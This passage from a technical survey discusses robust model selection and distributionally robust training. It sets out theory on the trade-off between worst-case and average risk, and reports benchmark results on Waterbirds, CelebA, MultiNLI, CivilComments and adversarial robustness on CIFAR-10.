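Halving $\delta$ halves the reduction in variance but divides its cost by four.

The theorem covers only small $\delta$ and requires a smooth, strictly convex loss, which in general rules out neural networks. Lower variance does not necessarily mean a lower loss for the worst group, although the worst group's loss follows the same pattern in the one-number example. In that example, moving from 0.1 to 0.11 raises the mean loss by 0.11% and cuts the variance by 4.9%.

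Gotoh and colleagues tried the method on a portfolio of ten industry funds, using only 50 months of returns. They estimated performance on new data by repeatedly resampling those months. Setting $\delta$ to 3 reduced the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and lowered its mean by 0.07%. Someone who chose $\delta$ by ordinary validation, which compares average performance, would have picked $\delta$ = 0 and missed this reduction in variance, because every robust portfolio had a slightly lower mean.

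An ambiguity set can also be too large. Modelers often make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio example, these confidence levels gave very conservative solutions. As $\delta$ increased, the variance fell quickly relative to the mean up to about $\delta$ = 5, and more slowly after that.

Robust training sometimes improves the mean as well. For logistic regression on breast cancer data, $\delta$ = 0.2 raised the average log-likelihood by 1.1% and cut its variance by about 33%. Gotoh and colleagues attribute such gains to a finite-sample effect. Robustness changes how much the fitted parameters vary between training samples, which can raise or lower the mean by an amount proportional to $\delta/n$. The effect disappears as the sample grows, so a gain of this kind is unlikely with a large dataset.

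### Why a small pool is less predictable

The argument above depends on having candidates arbitrarily close to the average optimum. A developer choosing among a dozen trained models may have none. If the pool in the one-number example contains only the predictions 0.1 and 0.5, the developer must give up either no in-distribution accuracy or the full 0.16, and can't choose the favorable trade-off at 0.2.

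The model with the lowest average loss in the pool may also be far from the true optimum. Even a small step toward robustness can then add a lot to the average loss relative to what it takes off the minority's. Suppose the pool contains only 0.3 and 0.31. Switching from 0.3 to 0.31 adds 0.0041 to the average loss and takes 0.0139 off the minority's, about 3 times as much. For a step of the same size from the optimum, 0.1, the reduction is 179 times the increase. Training with many different amounts of robustness would put more candidates near the smooth trade-off curve, but models that differ in learning rate or stopping point may not lie near one.

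One limit applies to every pool. Let $a$ be the ordinary winner, $b$ the robust winner and $W$ the worst-case risk over an ambiguity set that includes the in-distribution data. A model's average risk can't exceed its worst-case risk, and $b$ has the lowest worst-case risk in the pool, so $R_P(b) \le W(b) \le W(a)$. Subtracting $R_P(a)$ gives

$$R_P(b) - R_P(a) \le W(a) - R_P(a)$$

Robust selection can therefore raise average risk by at most the gap between the worst-case and average risks of the model that ordinary selection would choose. For a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$, that gap is at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of that model's losses. If few of those losses are far above the average, the increase has to be small. Duchi and Namkoong similarly remark that robustness should reduce typical performance only slightly when the data are light-tailed, meaning that extreme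 values are very rare.

The limit is often far above the actual loss of accuracy. For models A and B in the two-group example at the start, it allows a loss of up to 24.3 percentage points, but the actual loss is 0.9. It is most useful for ruling out a large loss, since a developer can compute it using only the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy.

### How much data the worst case needs

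The analysis above assumes that the risks are known. In practice, worst-case risk can be much harder to estimate than average risk because it depends on rare, high losses.

Duchi and Namkoong work out how much harder it is for f-divergence balls in which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$. They minimize the worst-case risk on a sample of $n$ examples and compare the result with the lowest possible worst-case risk. Apart from logarithmic factors, the excess shrinks at least as fast as

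$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}$$

The rate gets slower as $k$ falls below 2 and the ball grows.

| $k$ | Rate | Extra data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times as much |

They also prove lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors, so no procedure could improve on the rates by more than such factors on every distribution. The same rates apply to estimating the worst-case risk of one fixed model, so they limit robust validation as well as robust training.

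The difficult case in the proof is a model that almost always has no loss but very rarely has a large one. Suppose the loss is 1 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, so the average risk is 0.0001. With a chi-square ball ($k$ = 2) of radius 0.5, the worst-case risk is 0.0101, about a hundred times as high. With $k$ = 1.5 and the same radius, it is about 0.026. A validation set of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no example with nonzero loss. The developer would then estimate both risks at zero, which is close to the true average risk but far below the true worst-case risk.

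These rates describe the least favorable distributions. For a fixed distribution, Duchi and Namkoong recover the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for the fitted parameters if the problem is smooth, has a unique solution and has light enough tails. The tail condition requires a finite average for the losses raised to the power $2k_*$, which is the fourth power for $k$ = 2 and the sixth for $k$ = 1.5. Light tails therefore make the worst case easier to estimate, in addition to limiting the loss of in-distribution accuracy.

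The slow rates concern worst-case risk, so they don't directly lower in-distribution accuracy. But if the worst-case scores are noisy, a developer may give up average accuracy unnecessarily, by choosing a candidate whose worst case is no better than that of the candidate with the highest average accuracy.

### Costs in Duchi and Namkoong's experiments

Most of Duchi and Namkoong's experiments measure the effect of changing the training method from ERM to robust training. In one simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and gradually rotated the true decision boundary in the test data. With no rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss and the most robust classifier had the highest. Under large rotations, the order reversed.

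In another experiment, digit classifiers were trained on 60,000 images, almost all handwritten and the rest typed. Robust training raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. It lowered the error on typed digits from 6.0% to 5.2% when they made up 1% of the training data, and from 2.1% to 0.6% when they made up 10%. For the typed digit 9, a hard case, the error fell from 19% to about 11% when only 0.17% of the training images were typed. The gains were less reliable when the training data had no typed digits. The error on typed 9s fell from 30% to 26%, but the error on typed 6s rose from 36% to 38%.

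Their crime-rate regression shows a similar trade. As the ambiguity set grew, the median error across communities rose slowly and the largest error fell.

In a task with 120 dog breeds, robust training appeared to improve in-distribution accuracy. The share of photographs with the right breed among the model's top five predictions rose from about 28% to 38% overall, and from 3% to 17% for the hardest breed. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that robust training worked as regularization and kept the models from overfitting. They caution against drawing conclusions from this case.

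In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong selected the shape and radius of the ambiguity set with their worst-fifth score, which groups held-out examples by label value. The data had a 90% majority and a 10% minority that followed different linear relations, and the training procedure was not given group membership. Selecting this way lowered the minority's loss and reduced average performance very little. In a variant with a continuous range of groups, they judged the same rule somewhat too conservative. Selecting by loss on only 100 examples from a moderately unusual group worked better in that variant, even for a rarer group that never appeared in training.

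### The size of the ambiguity set and target error

A loss of in-distribution accuracy is worth accepting only if it brings a gain on the target distribution. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive an upper bound on the target error of DRO over a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$. Target error here means selection regret, with every available model counted as part of the pool. With high probability it is at most

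$$L\cdot(d-r)_+ + \big[W_r(\theta_S) - R_S(\theta_S)\big] + (J_S - J_T) + O(n^{-1/2})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the training and target distributions, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as an example moves. The model $\theta_S$ is the best for the training distribution, with average risk $R_S$ and worst-case risk $W_r$ over the ball. $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the lowest achievable losses on the training and target distributions.

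Widening the ball leaves less of the shift uncovered, until $r$ reaches $d$ and the ball contains the target. But the bracketed term also grows with $r$. This term is the same gap between worst-case and average risk that limited the loss of in-distribution accuracy when selecting from a finite pool. The bound also applies to such a pool, because it doesn't require a continuous range of models. It does require bounded data and a loss that changes gradually as examples move, which excludes plain classification error because it jumps at the decision boundary.

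For ERM, the radius and the bracketed term are both zero, which leaves $L$ times the full distance $d$. Each unit of radius reduces the term for the uncovered part of the shift by $L$ and adds at most $L$ to the bracketed term on average. Widening the ball therefore lowers the bound only if the worst-case risk of the training-optimal model grows by less than $L$ per unit of radius.

The second-order argument fails in the worked example that Li, Mao and colleagues use, because the loss has a sharp corner at its minimum instead of a flat bottom. The loss is $|1 - xz|$, the developer chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, and all the training data have $z = 1$. ERM chooses $x = 1$, which has no training loss. The first two terms of the DRO bound add up to the larger of $r$ and $d$, so no radius improves on ERM's bound. DRO makes the same choice as ERM for any radius below 1. Above 1, it chooses $x = 0$,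 and the training loss jumps from 0 to 1.

In an alternative called *robust satisficing*, the developer first decides how much extra average training loss to accept, then looks for the model whose loss grows most slowly as the data move away from the training distribution. Accepting an extra 0.5 in this example leads to $x$ = 0.5. Under a large shift in one direction, where the target data all have $z$ = 3, the loss is 0.5, compared with 2 for ERM. Under a shift in the other direction, where they all have $z$ = 0.5, the loss is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for ERM.

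Which of the two robust methods has the lower upper bound on error also depends on what the developer knows about the shift. If the developer knows its size but not its direction, DRO with a radius equal to that size has the lower bound. If the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, robust satisficing does. Because these are only upper bounds, the method with the lower bound may still have the higher error.

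### Finite samples and the balance between groups

Fallah and colleagues study how a developer can reach a chosen balance between groups with limited data, in the case of linear regression with two groups. They plot each model's risk on one group against its risk on the other. A model is on their *fairness-accuracy frontier* if lowering either group's risk, or the gap between the two risks, would raise another of these three quantities. If a model with equal risks lies between the groups' own best models, minimizing a weighted average of the two risks gives the whole frontier as the weights vary. Switching from the average criterion to the worst-case one then means changing the weights. In the original one-number example, a weight of 0.9 on the majority gives the prediction 0.1, and a weight of 0.5 gives the minimax prediction.

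Sampling error moves the fitted model away from the chosen point. Fallah and colleagues show that this raises the weighted loss by an amount that is second order in the size of the error, while each group's loss generally changes to first order and can rise or fall. If the developer aims for a prediction of 0.1 and gets 0.12, the average loss rises by 0.0004, but the minority's loss falls by 0.0356 and the majority's rises by 0.0044. Under some conditions on the inputs, and with enough data, the probability that any given group does better under the fitted model than under the intended one is nearly one half or more.

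Two models trained on different samples can therefore have almost the same average loss but noticeably different group losses. Robust selection among such models could lower the worst group's loss while raising the average loss very little, as long as the validation set is large enough to measure the group losses accurately.

The intended balance also affects how much data the developer needs from each group. If the groups have the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the same input distribution, the expected excess in the weighted loss is roughly proportional to

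$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\lambda^2}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_2}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the first group and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sample sizes. With a noise variance of 1 and 900 majority and 100 minority examples, this comes to 0.001 for a majority weight of 0.9 and 0.0028 for equal weights. Aiming for the minimax prediction nearly triples the estimation error because half of the result now depends on 100 people. With 500 examples from each group, equal weights would bring the figure back to 0.001.

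This calculation assumes the developer already knows how the inputs vary within each group, perhaps from a large set of unlabeled records. In that case, the estimation error doesn't depend on how much the groups' best models differ. If the developer must estimate this variation from the same sample, Fallah and colleagues find an additional error that grows with the difference between those models. When the difference is large, they recommend similar sample sizes for both groups, even if the objective gives one group much more weight.

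## Measured costs on benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how much in-distribution accuracy is lost through robust selection comes from a few public datasets in which an easy cue usually predicts the right label but misleads the model on a small group of examples. A few studies compare selection rules over the same trained models, but many more compare training methods, which gives less evidence about selection.

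### Four datasets with misleading cues

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses four datasets that recur in this literature. For Waterbirds, researchers pasted cut-out photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, and the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind appear on their usual background. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether celebrities in photographs have blond hair. In MultiNLI, the model must classify whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words like "never" or "nothing". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the toxicity label is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups.

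| Dataset | Group where ERM does worst | Share of training data | ERM accuracy on that group | ERM average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 72.6% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| MultiNLI | Neither, with a negation word | 1.0% | 67.9% | 82.4% |
| CivilComments | Toxic, mentions Christians | 0.9% | 57.4% | 92.6% |

The Waterbirds validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so a plain average over them doesn't measure in-distribution accuracy. ERM would score about 86% on that average. Weighting its accuracy on each of the four groups by the group's share of the training data gives 97.3%, the figure Liu and colleagues report.

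### Changing only the selection rule

Liu and colleagues tuned three training methods twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. All three aim to improve accuracy on the worst group without group labels on the training data. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss on the highest-loss examples. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples the biased model does poorly on. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains a second model with extra copies of the examples the first misclassified.

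| Method and dataset | Worst-group accuracy, tuned by average | Worst-group accuracy, tuned by worst group | Average accuracy, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO, Waterbirds | 62.0% | 75.9% | 96.0% |
| Learning from Failure, Waterbirds | 44.1% | 78.0% | 91.2% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 62.5% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| CVaR DRO, CelebA | 36.1% | 64.4% | 82.5% |
| Learning from Failure, CelebA | 24.4% | 77.2% | 85.1% |
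| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 40.6% | 81.1% | 88.0% |

Tuning by worst-group accuracy rather than average accuracy raised worst-group accuracy by 14 to 53 points. When tuned by average accuracy, all three methods did worse on the worst group than plain ERM tuned by worst-group accuracy, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Changing only the selection rule therefore helped the worst group more than changing only the training method. Liu and colleagues found that tuning by average accuracy typically leads to weaker penalties on large weights and more training epochs.

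The loss in average accuracy is harder to estimate from this comparison, because Liu and colleagues don't report average accuracy for the models tuned by it. On CelebA the loss is probably not small. About 85% of the people in the training photographs are not blond, so a model that always answered "not blond" would have an average accuracy of about 85%. When tuned by worst-group accuracy, CVaR DRO scores below 85% on average and Learning from Failure scores about 85%.

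Sagawa and colleagues trained three group DRO models on CelebA. Choosing among them by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy lowers average accuracy by 2.9 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 47.2 points, although three models is a small pool.

A larger comparison by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, supports the same conclusion about the gain. It tested seven methods on the four datasets, with 50 random hyperparameter settings per method and dataset and five runs per setting. Four of the methods are ordinary training on balanced data. They either subsample the larger classes or groups to the size of the smallest, or sample examples so that each class or group appears equally often. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

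| Training method | Selected by worst group | Selected by average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

Every entry in the first column is higher than every entry in the second. Changing the selection rule improved ERM's worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points. Changing the training method from ERM to group DRO, with worst-group selection for both, improved it by 7.0 points. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most in the validation set and much less in training. They report only worst-group accuracy, so their experiment also does not measure the loss in average accuracy.

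Some of the gain comes from choosing more strongly regularized models. When Idrissi and colleagues restricted the pool to models with weak regularization and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 9.4 points for ERM and 10.3 for group DRO. It fell by only 1.5 points for group subsampling, which was also the method least affected by selecting models by average accuracy.

The breadth of the pool of candidate models also affects the result. ERM selected by worst-group accuracy reached 47.2% on CelebA's worst group in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues tried three combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. Idrissi and colleagues later searched more widely, and their best combination was not among those three. With a gap of more than 30 points for the same method on the same dataset, it is risky to credit a training method with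 an improvement that a wider search over ERM models might have produced.

Selecting models by worst-group accuracy may not require many group labels. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, or 119 images, and Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst group. With a twentieth of the set, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

### Selection without group labels

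A developer with no group labels could still select models by their worst-case performance over an ambiguity set. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* tests this on BiasedSST, a set of movie reviews with "so," added to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier that looked only for the added word would be right 95% of the time but wrong on every positive review that had it.

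The candidates were 50 checkpoints from one training run. The training method pairs the classifier with an adversary, a language model that assigns higher weights to examples on which the classifier does badly. The selection rule works in three steps:

1. Save the adversary at every checkpoint, which gives a collection of alternative weightings of the validation set.
2. Discard any adversary whose weighting is too far from the original data, as measured by an f-divergence.
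3. Score each checkpoint by its highest weighted loss over the remaining adversaries, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest score.

| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Worst-group validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.0% |
| Highest loss over all adversaries | 25.2% |
| The same, with distant adversaries discarded | 31.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy, with group labels | 51.0% |

Ordinary validation chose a checkpoint that misclassified every example in the worst group, as a classifier relying only on the word "so" would. The adversaries recovered about 60% of what group labels achieved. A version that needs fewer resources, keeping only the best checkpoint so far, did about as well at 32.2%.

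The choice of rule mattered much less for hyperparameters. Worst-group accuracy was 31.0% when selecting among seven settings by average accuracy, 35.7% by the adversaries, and 38.3% with group labels. With standard deviations of around 12 points, these differences may be noise. A worst-case rule had already chosen the checkpoint within each run, which had probably removed the worst candidates.

When the labels themselves are unbalanced, a simpler substitute is *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever label the model gets wrong most often. It can be computed from any labeled validation set. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, then compared it with other stopping rules that use no group labels. The table shows how many percentage points worst-group test accuracy fell below that of the best possible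 stopping point.

| Dataset | Stopping by worst-class accuracy | Stopping by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.8 | 15.0 |

These shortfalls are selection regrets, with the worst group as the target distribution. Selecting by worst-class accuracy works well when the worst group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do on CelebA. It helps little on MetaShift, where neither selection rule has a large shortfall.

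It can also miss a serious failure. Liu and colleagues' ERM model correctly classifies 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women. The training data contains about 16 blond women for every blond man. At the same proportions, accuracy on the blond class would be about 87%, and the failure on blond men would barely show. The 5-point shortfall on CelebA, the largest in the table, may reflect this.

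Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case *precision*, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Average accuracy can understate this loss. These invented classifiers, applied to 10,000 patients of whom 1,000 have a disease, show how precision can fall much faster than accuracy.

| | Cases found | False alarms | Worst-class accuracy | Average accuracy | Precision |
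|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 500 | 90 | 50% | 94.1% | 85% |
| Second classifier | 800 | 900 | 80% | 89.0% | 47% |

Choosing the second classifier lowers average accuracy by only 5.1 points, but more than half of the patients it flags are healthy. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to them next, such as a cheap follow-up test or surgery.

### Changing the training method as well

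Liu and colleagues report average and worst-group accuracy for five training methods, all tuned by worst-group accuracy. The group DRO figures for the first three datasets come from Sagawa and colleagues. Each cell lists average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
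| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 80.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

A developer choosing among these five finished models would pick ERM on every dataset under ordinary selection and group DRO under robust selection. Choosing group DRO over ERM would lower average accuracy by 3.8 points on Waterbirds, 2.7 on CelebA, 1.0 on MultiNLI and 3.7 on CivilComments, and raise worst-group accuracy by 18.8, 41.7, 9.8 and 12.5 points, respectively. The drops in average accuracy may be underestimates, because each ERM model had already been chosen over other ERM models for its worst-group accuracy, and one of those others may have had a better average.

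Group DRO has higher average and worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure on the first three datasets. On CelebA, Just Train Twice loses 7.6 points of average accuracy relative to ERM, while group DRO loses only 2.7 and does better on the worst group. Most of the 7.6-point loss therefore comes from training without group labels, and much less comes from robustness itself. On CivilComments, Just Train Twice is 0.6 points below group DRO on the worst group but 2.2 points higher on average, so a developer might reasonably prefer it there.

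Average accuracy also drops further as a developer asks for more robustness. On Waterbirds, the group DRO model with a strong weight penalty has 96.6% average accuracy, 0.7 points below ERM in the table, and 84.6% worst-group accuracy, 12.0 points above it. Sagawa and colleagues reached the table's 91.4% worst-group accuracy by also pushing for lower training losses on the smaller groups, which added another 6.8 points but lowered average accuracy by 3.1 more. This fits the theoretical result that the first gains in robustness require giving up little average accuracy, although three models trained in two different studies are weak evidence for the shape of a curve.

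BiasedSST doesn't follow that pattern. The thesis compares ERM with four kinds of DRO:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.1% | 2.2% |
| DRO over topics found automatically | 95.0% | 5.2% |
| DRO over a divergence ball | 92.5% | 28.1% |
| DRO with a language model as adversary | 84.2% | 35.0% |
| DRO with the true groups | 77.9% | 67.7% |

Compared with ERM, the divergence ball raises worst-case accuracy by 26 points and lowers in-distribution accuracy by 2.6. Moving from there to the language model adversary loses another 8.2 points of in-distribution accuracy and adds only 6.9 points of worst-case accuracy. Moving next to the true groups loses 6.3 and adds 32.7. Each method searches for the worst case in a different way, so the five models don't lie along one smooth trade-off curve. The total loss of 17 points is also far larger than the losses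 in the previous table. In BiasedSST the cue alone gives 95% accuracy, so a model that stops using it has to predict sentiment from the content of the review, which is harder.

Elaborate training may not be necessary. In a study by Idrissi and colleagues, group subsampling came within 1.7 points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy, and each epoch was about seven times faster. On Waterbirds, subsampling kept 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 from each group, and reached 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO. The standard deviations were 1.1 and 3.4 points, so it is hard to tell which method is more accurate. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether benchmarks on which models do well with so little training data reflect a real problem.

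MultiNLI was the exception, with group DRO reaching 78.0% and group subsampling 68.9%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words affect only a small part of this dataset, so discarding most of the data to remove the cue does more harm than good.

Robust training gained almost nothing on some kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues compared methods without group labels for training or validation, so group DRO used classes instead of groups. On CheXpert, where one label is much rarer than the other, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. On MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset, the main problem is that some patient groups are underrepresented. ERM scored 68.6% there and group DRO scored 67.4%. None of the methods improved much on groups that were entirely absent from training.

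Results on medical records were similarly discouraging. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that, with few exceptions, no approach did better for every patient group than standard training on all the data. If robust training produces no model with better worst-case performance, adding its models to the candidate pool does not improve robust selection.

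Most of the neural networks in these comparisons are ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Both are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how newer models will perform. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining image models on larger and more varied datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy, which would leave less for robust selection to correct.

### CivilComments in 2026

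A more recent experiment shows that the selection rule can't make up for a poor pool of candidate models. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, also used CivilComments, but with a deliberately simple model, a linear classifier on fixed features that record short sequences in the text. They chose the settings for every method, including ERM, by worst-case validation.

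| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| LV-Group | 82.8% | 51.6% |

ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 2.2%, even though the model was selected for the highest worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues report that nearly 89% of the comments in one version of the training data are not toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would have about the same average accuracy as ERM. In the study by Liu and colleagues, BERT trained with ERM had an average accuracy only 3.5 points higher, but its worst-group accuracy was 57.4%.

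LV-Group is the new method. It extends group DRO to allow for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the future data that fits none of the known groups. It first sets aside unusual training examples and then minimizes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{highest average loss in any group} \;+\; \varepsilon\times\text{highest loss on any single input}$$

where both maxima are over the region that contains the remaining data. Group DRO trained on the same filtered data did slightly worse than ordinary group DRO, at 76.8% and 45.3%. The filtering therefore doesn't explain the improvement, which leaves the second term of the formula as the likely source.

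Robust selection would choose LV-Group from this pool, which loses 6.3 points of in-distribution accuracy relative to ERM and gains 49.4 points of worst-case accuracy. Before LV-Group joined the pool, it would have chosen group DRO, which loses 12.1 points and gains 43.4. Adding one good candidate roughly halved the loss and improved the worst case. LV-Group's worst-case accuracy of 51.6% is still little better than guessing on a yes/no question, and a developer might decide that none of these models is fit for use.

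### Small malicious changes to the input

Adversarial robustness is a model's performance under the worst allowed change to each input. For images, the usual test lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to a small fixed amount. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on the unaltered images. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may also leave an image unaltered.

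Researchers measure robust accuracy by running strong attacks on a model and counting the images it still classifies correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the same set of attacks to every entry. Its baseline for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has a clean accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of zero. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

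If these were the only two models available, selecting for robustness would lower clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raise robust accuracy by almost 74 points. The comparison favors robust training because the 2024 model is much larger and was also trained on many generated images. An ordinary model of the same size, trained with the same extra images, would probably have higher clean accuracy than the baseline.

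Choosing a checkpoint by clean accuracy can also undo some of the benefit of robust training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, followed models through long runs of adversarial training. Robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, then fell for the rest of the run, while clean accuracy kept improving. The checkpoint with the best clean accuracy therefore came well after the peak in robust accuracy.

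They called this *robust overfitting*, and found that early stopping matched the gains of almost all the improved adversarial training methods published until then. As with worst-group accuracy, choosing a better checkpoint could achieve much of the gain credited to better training.

### Whether clean and robust accuracy must conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Their argument rests on an example with two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, so it gives very little information about the label on its own.

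With $p$ = 95%, $d$ = 900 and $\eta$ = 0.1, the average of the weak features has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1/30, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 moves that mean to $-0.1y$, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.2 can't change the sign of a feature whose value is 1 or -1. Choosing the second classifier over the first lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points and raises robust accuracy by about 95 points.

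Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier avoids the conflict. If an attacker can shift each feature by at least $2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ = 95%, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images with different labels in several standard datasets. They found that the images were almost always more than twice as far apart as the largest change the attacker can make. At that distance, an attack can't produce an image that could have come from either class. They prove that when classes are separated in this way, a classifier whose output changes slowly enough from one image to the next can have perfect clean and robust accuracy. They attribute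 the accuracy lost in practice to training methods that fail to find such a classifier.

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different data. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features of the two classes overlap, so the classes lack the separation that the other proof requires. The two groups disagree about which case real images resemble, and the measured distances support Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues. Their result does not establish how much data it would take to learn the ideal classifier, and the amount could be very large.

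The dispute matters less for model selection than for research on training, because a developer can only choose among models that have already been trained. If one model has 95% clean accuracy and no robustness, and another has 87% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, choosing the second means losing 8 points of clean accuracy, whether or not a better training method could have avoided the loss. The dispute mainly affects whether it is worth delaying the choice to train more candidates.

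## When the worst-case ranking equals the ordinary ranking

Robust validation adds the work of choosing an ambiguity set and, often, labeling groups. In some cases a developer can prove in advance that this work won't change which candidate ranks first.

### One candidate that is best everywhere

The simplest case is a candidate $a$ with the lowest expected loss on every distribution in the ambiguity set. For any rival $f$ and any distribution $Q$ in the set, $R_Q(a) \le R_Q(f) \le W(f)$, where $W$ is worst-case risk. This holds for every $Q$, so $W(a) \le W(f)$. If the set includes the in-distribution data, $a$ also wins under ordinary validation. Its worst-case regret within the pool is zero.

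When the groups are named, a developer only has to compare the candidates group by group, because a candidate with the lowest error in each group also has the lowest error on every mixture of them. If there are many small groups, noise makes it hard for any candidate to come first in all of them. With 20 small groups, even the best candidate will probably come second in a few by chance.

A model can also rank first under both rules without having the lowest error on every group. The third model, introduced alongside models A and B at the start, did so even though A had a lower error on the majority group.

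A similar check works for CVaR and f-divergence balls, which have no named groups. These sets treat all validation examples alike, so a model's score depends only on its list of losses, not on which example has which loss. The developer can sort each model's losses from highest to lowest. If one model's loss is no higher than the other's at every position, its score is no higher under CVaR at any $\alpha$ or an f-divergence ball of any radius. For example, a model with losses of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 ranks ahead of one with losses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, even if the first model's 0.9 falls on the example where the second model's loss is 0.3.

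### Why counting mistakes gives the same order

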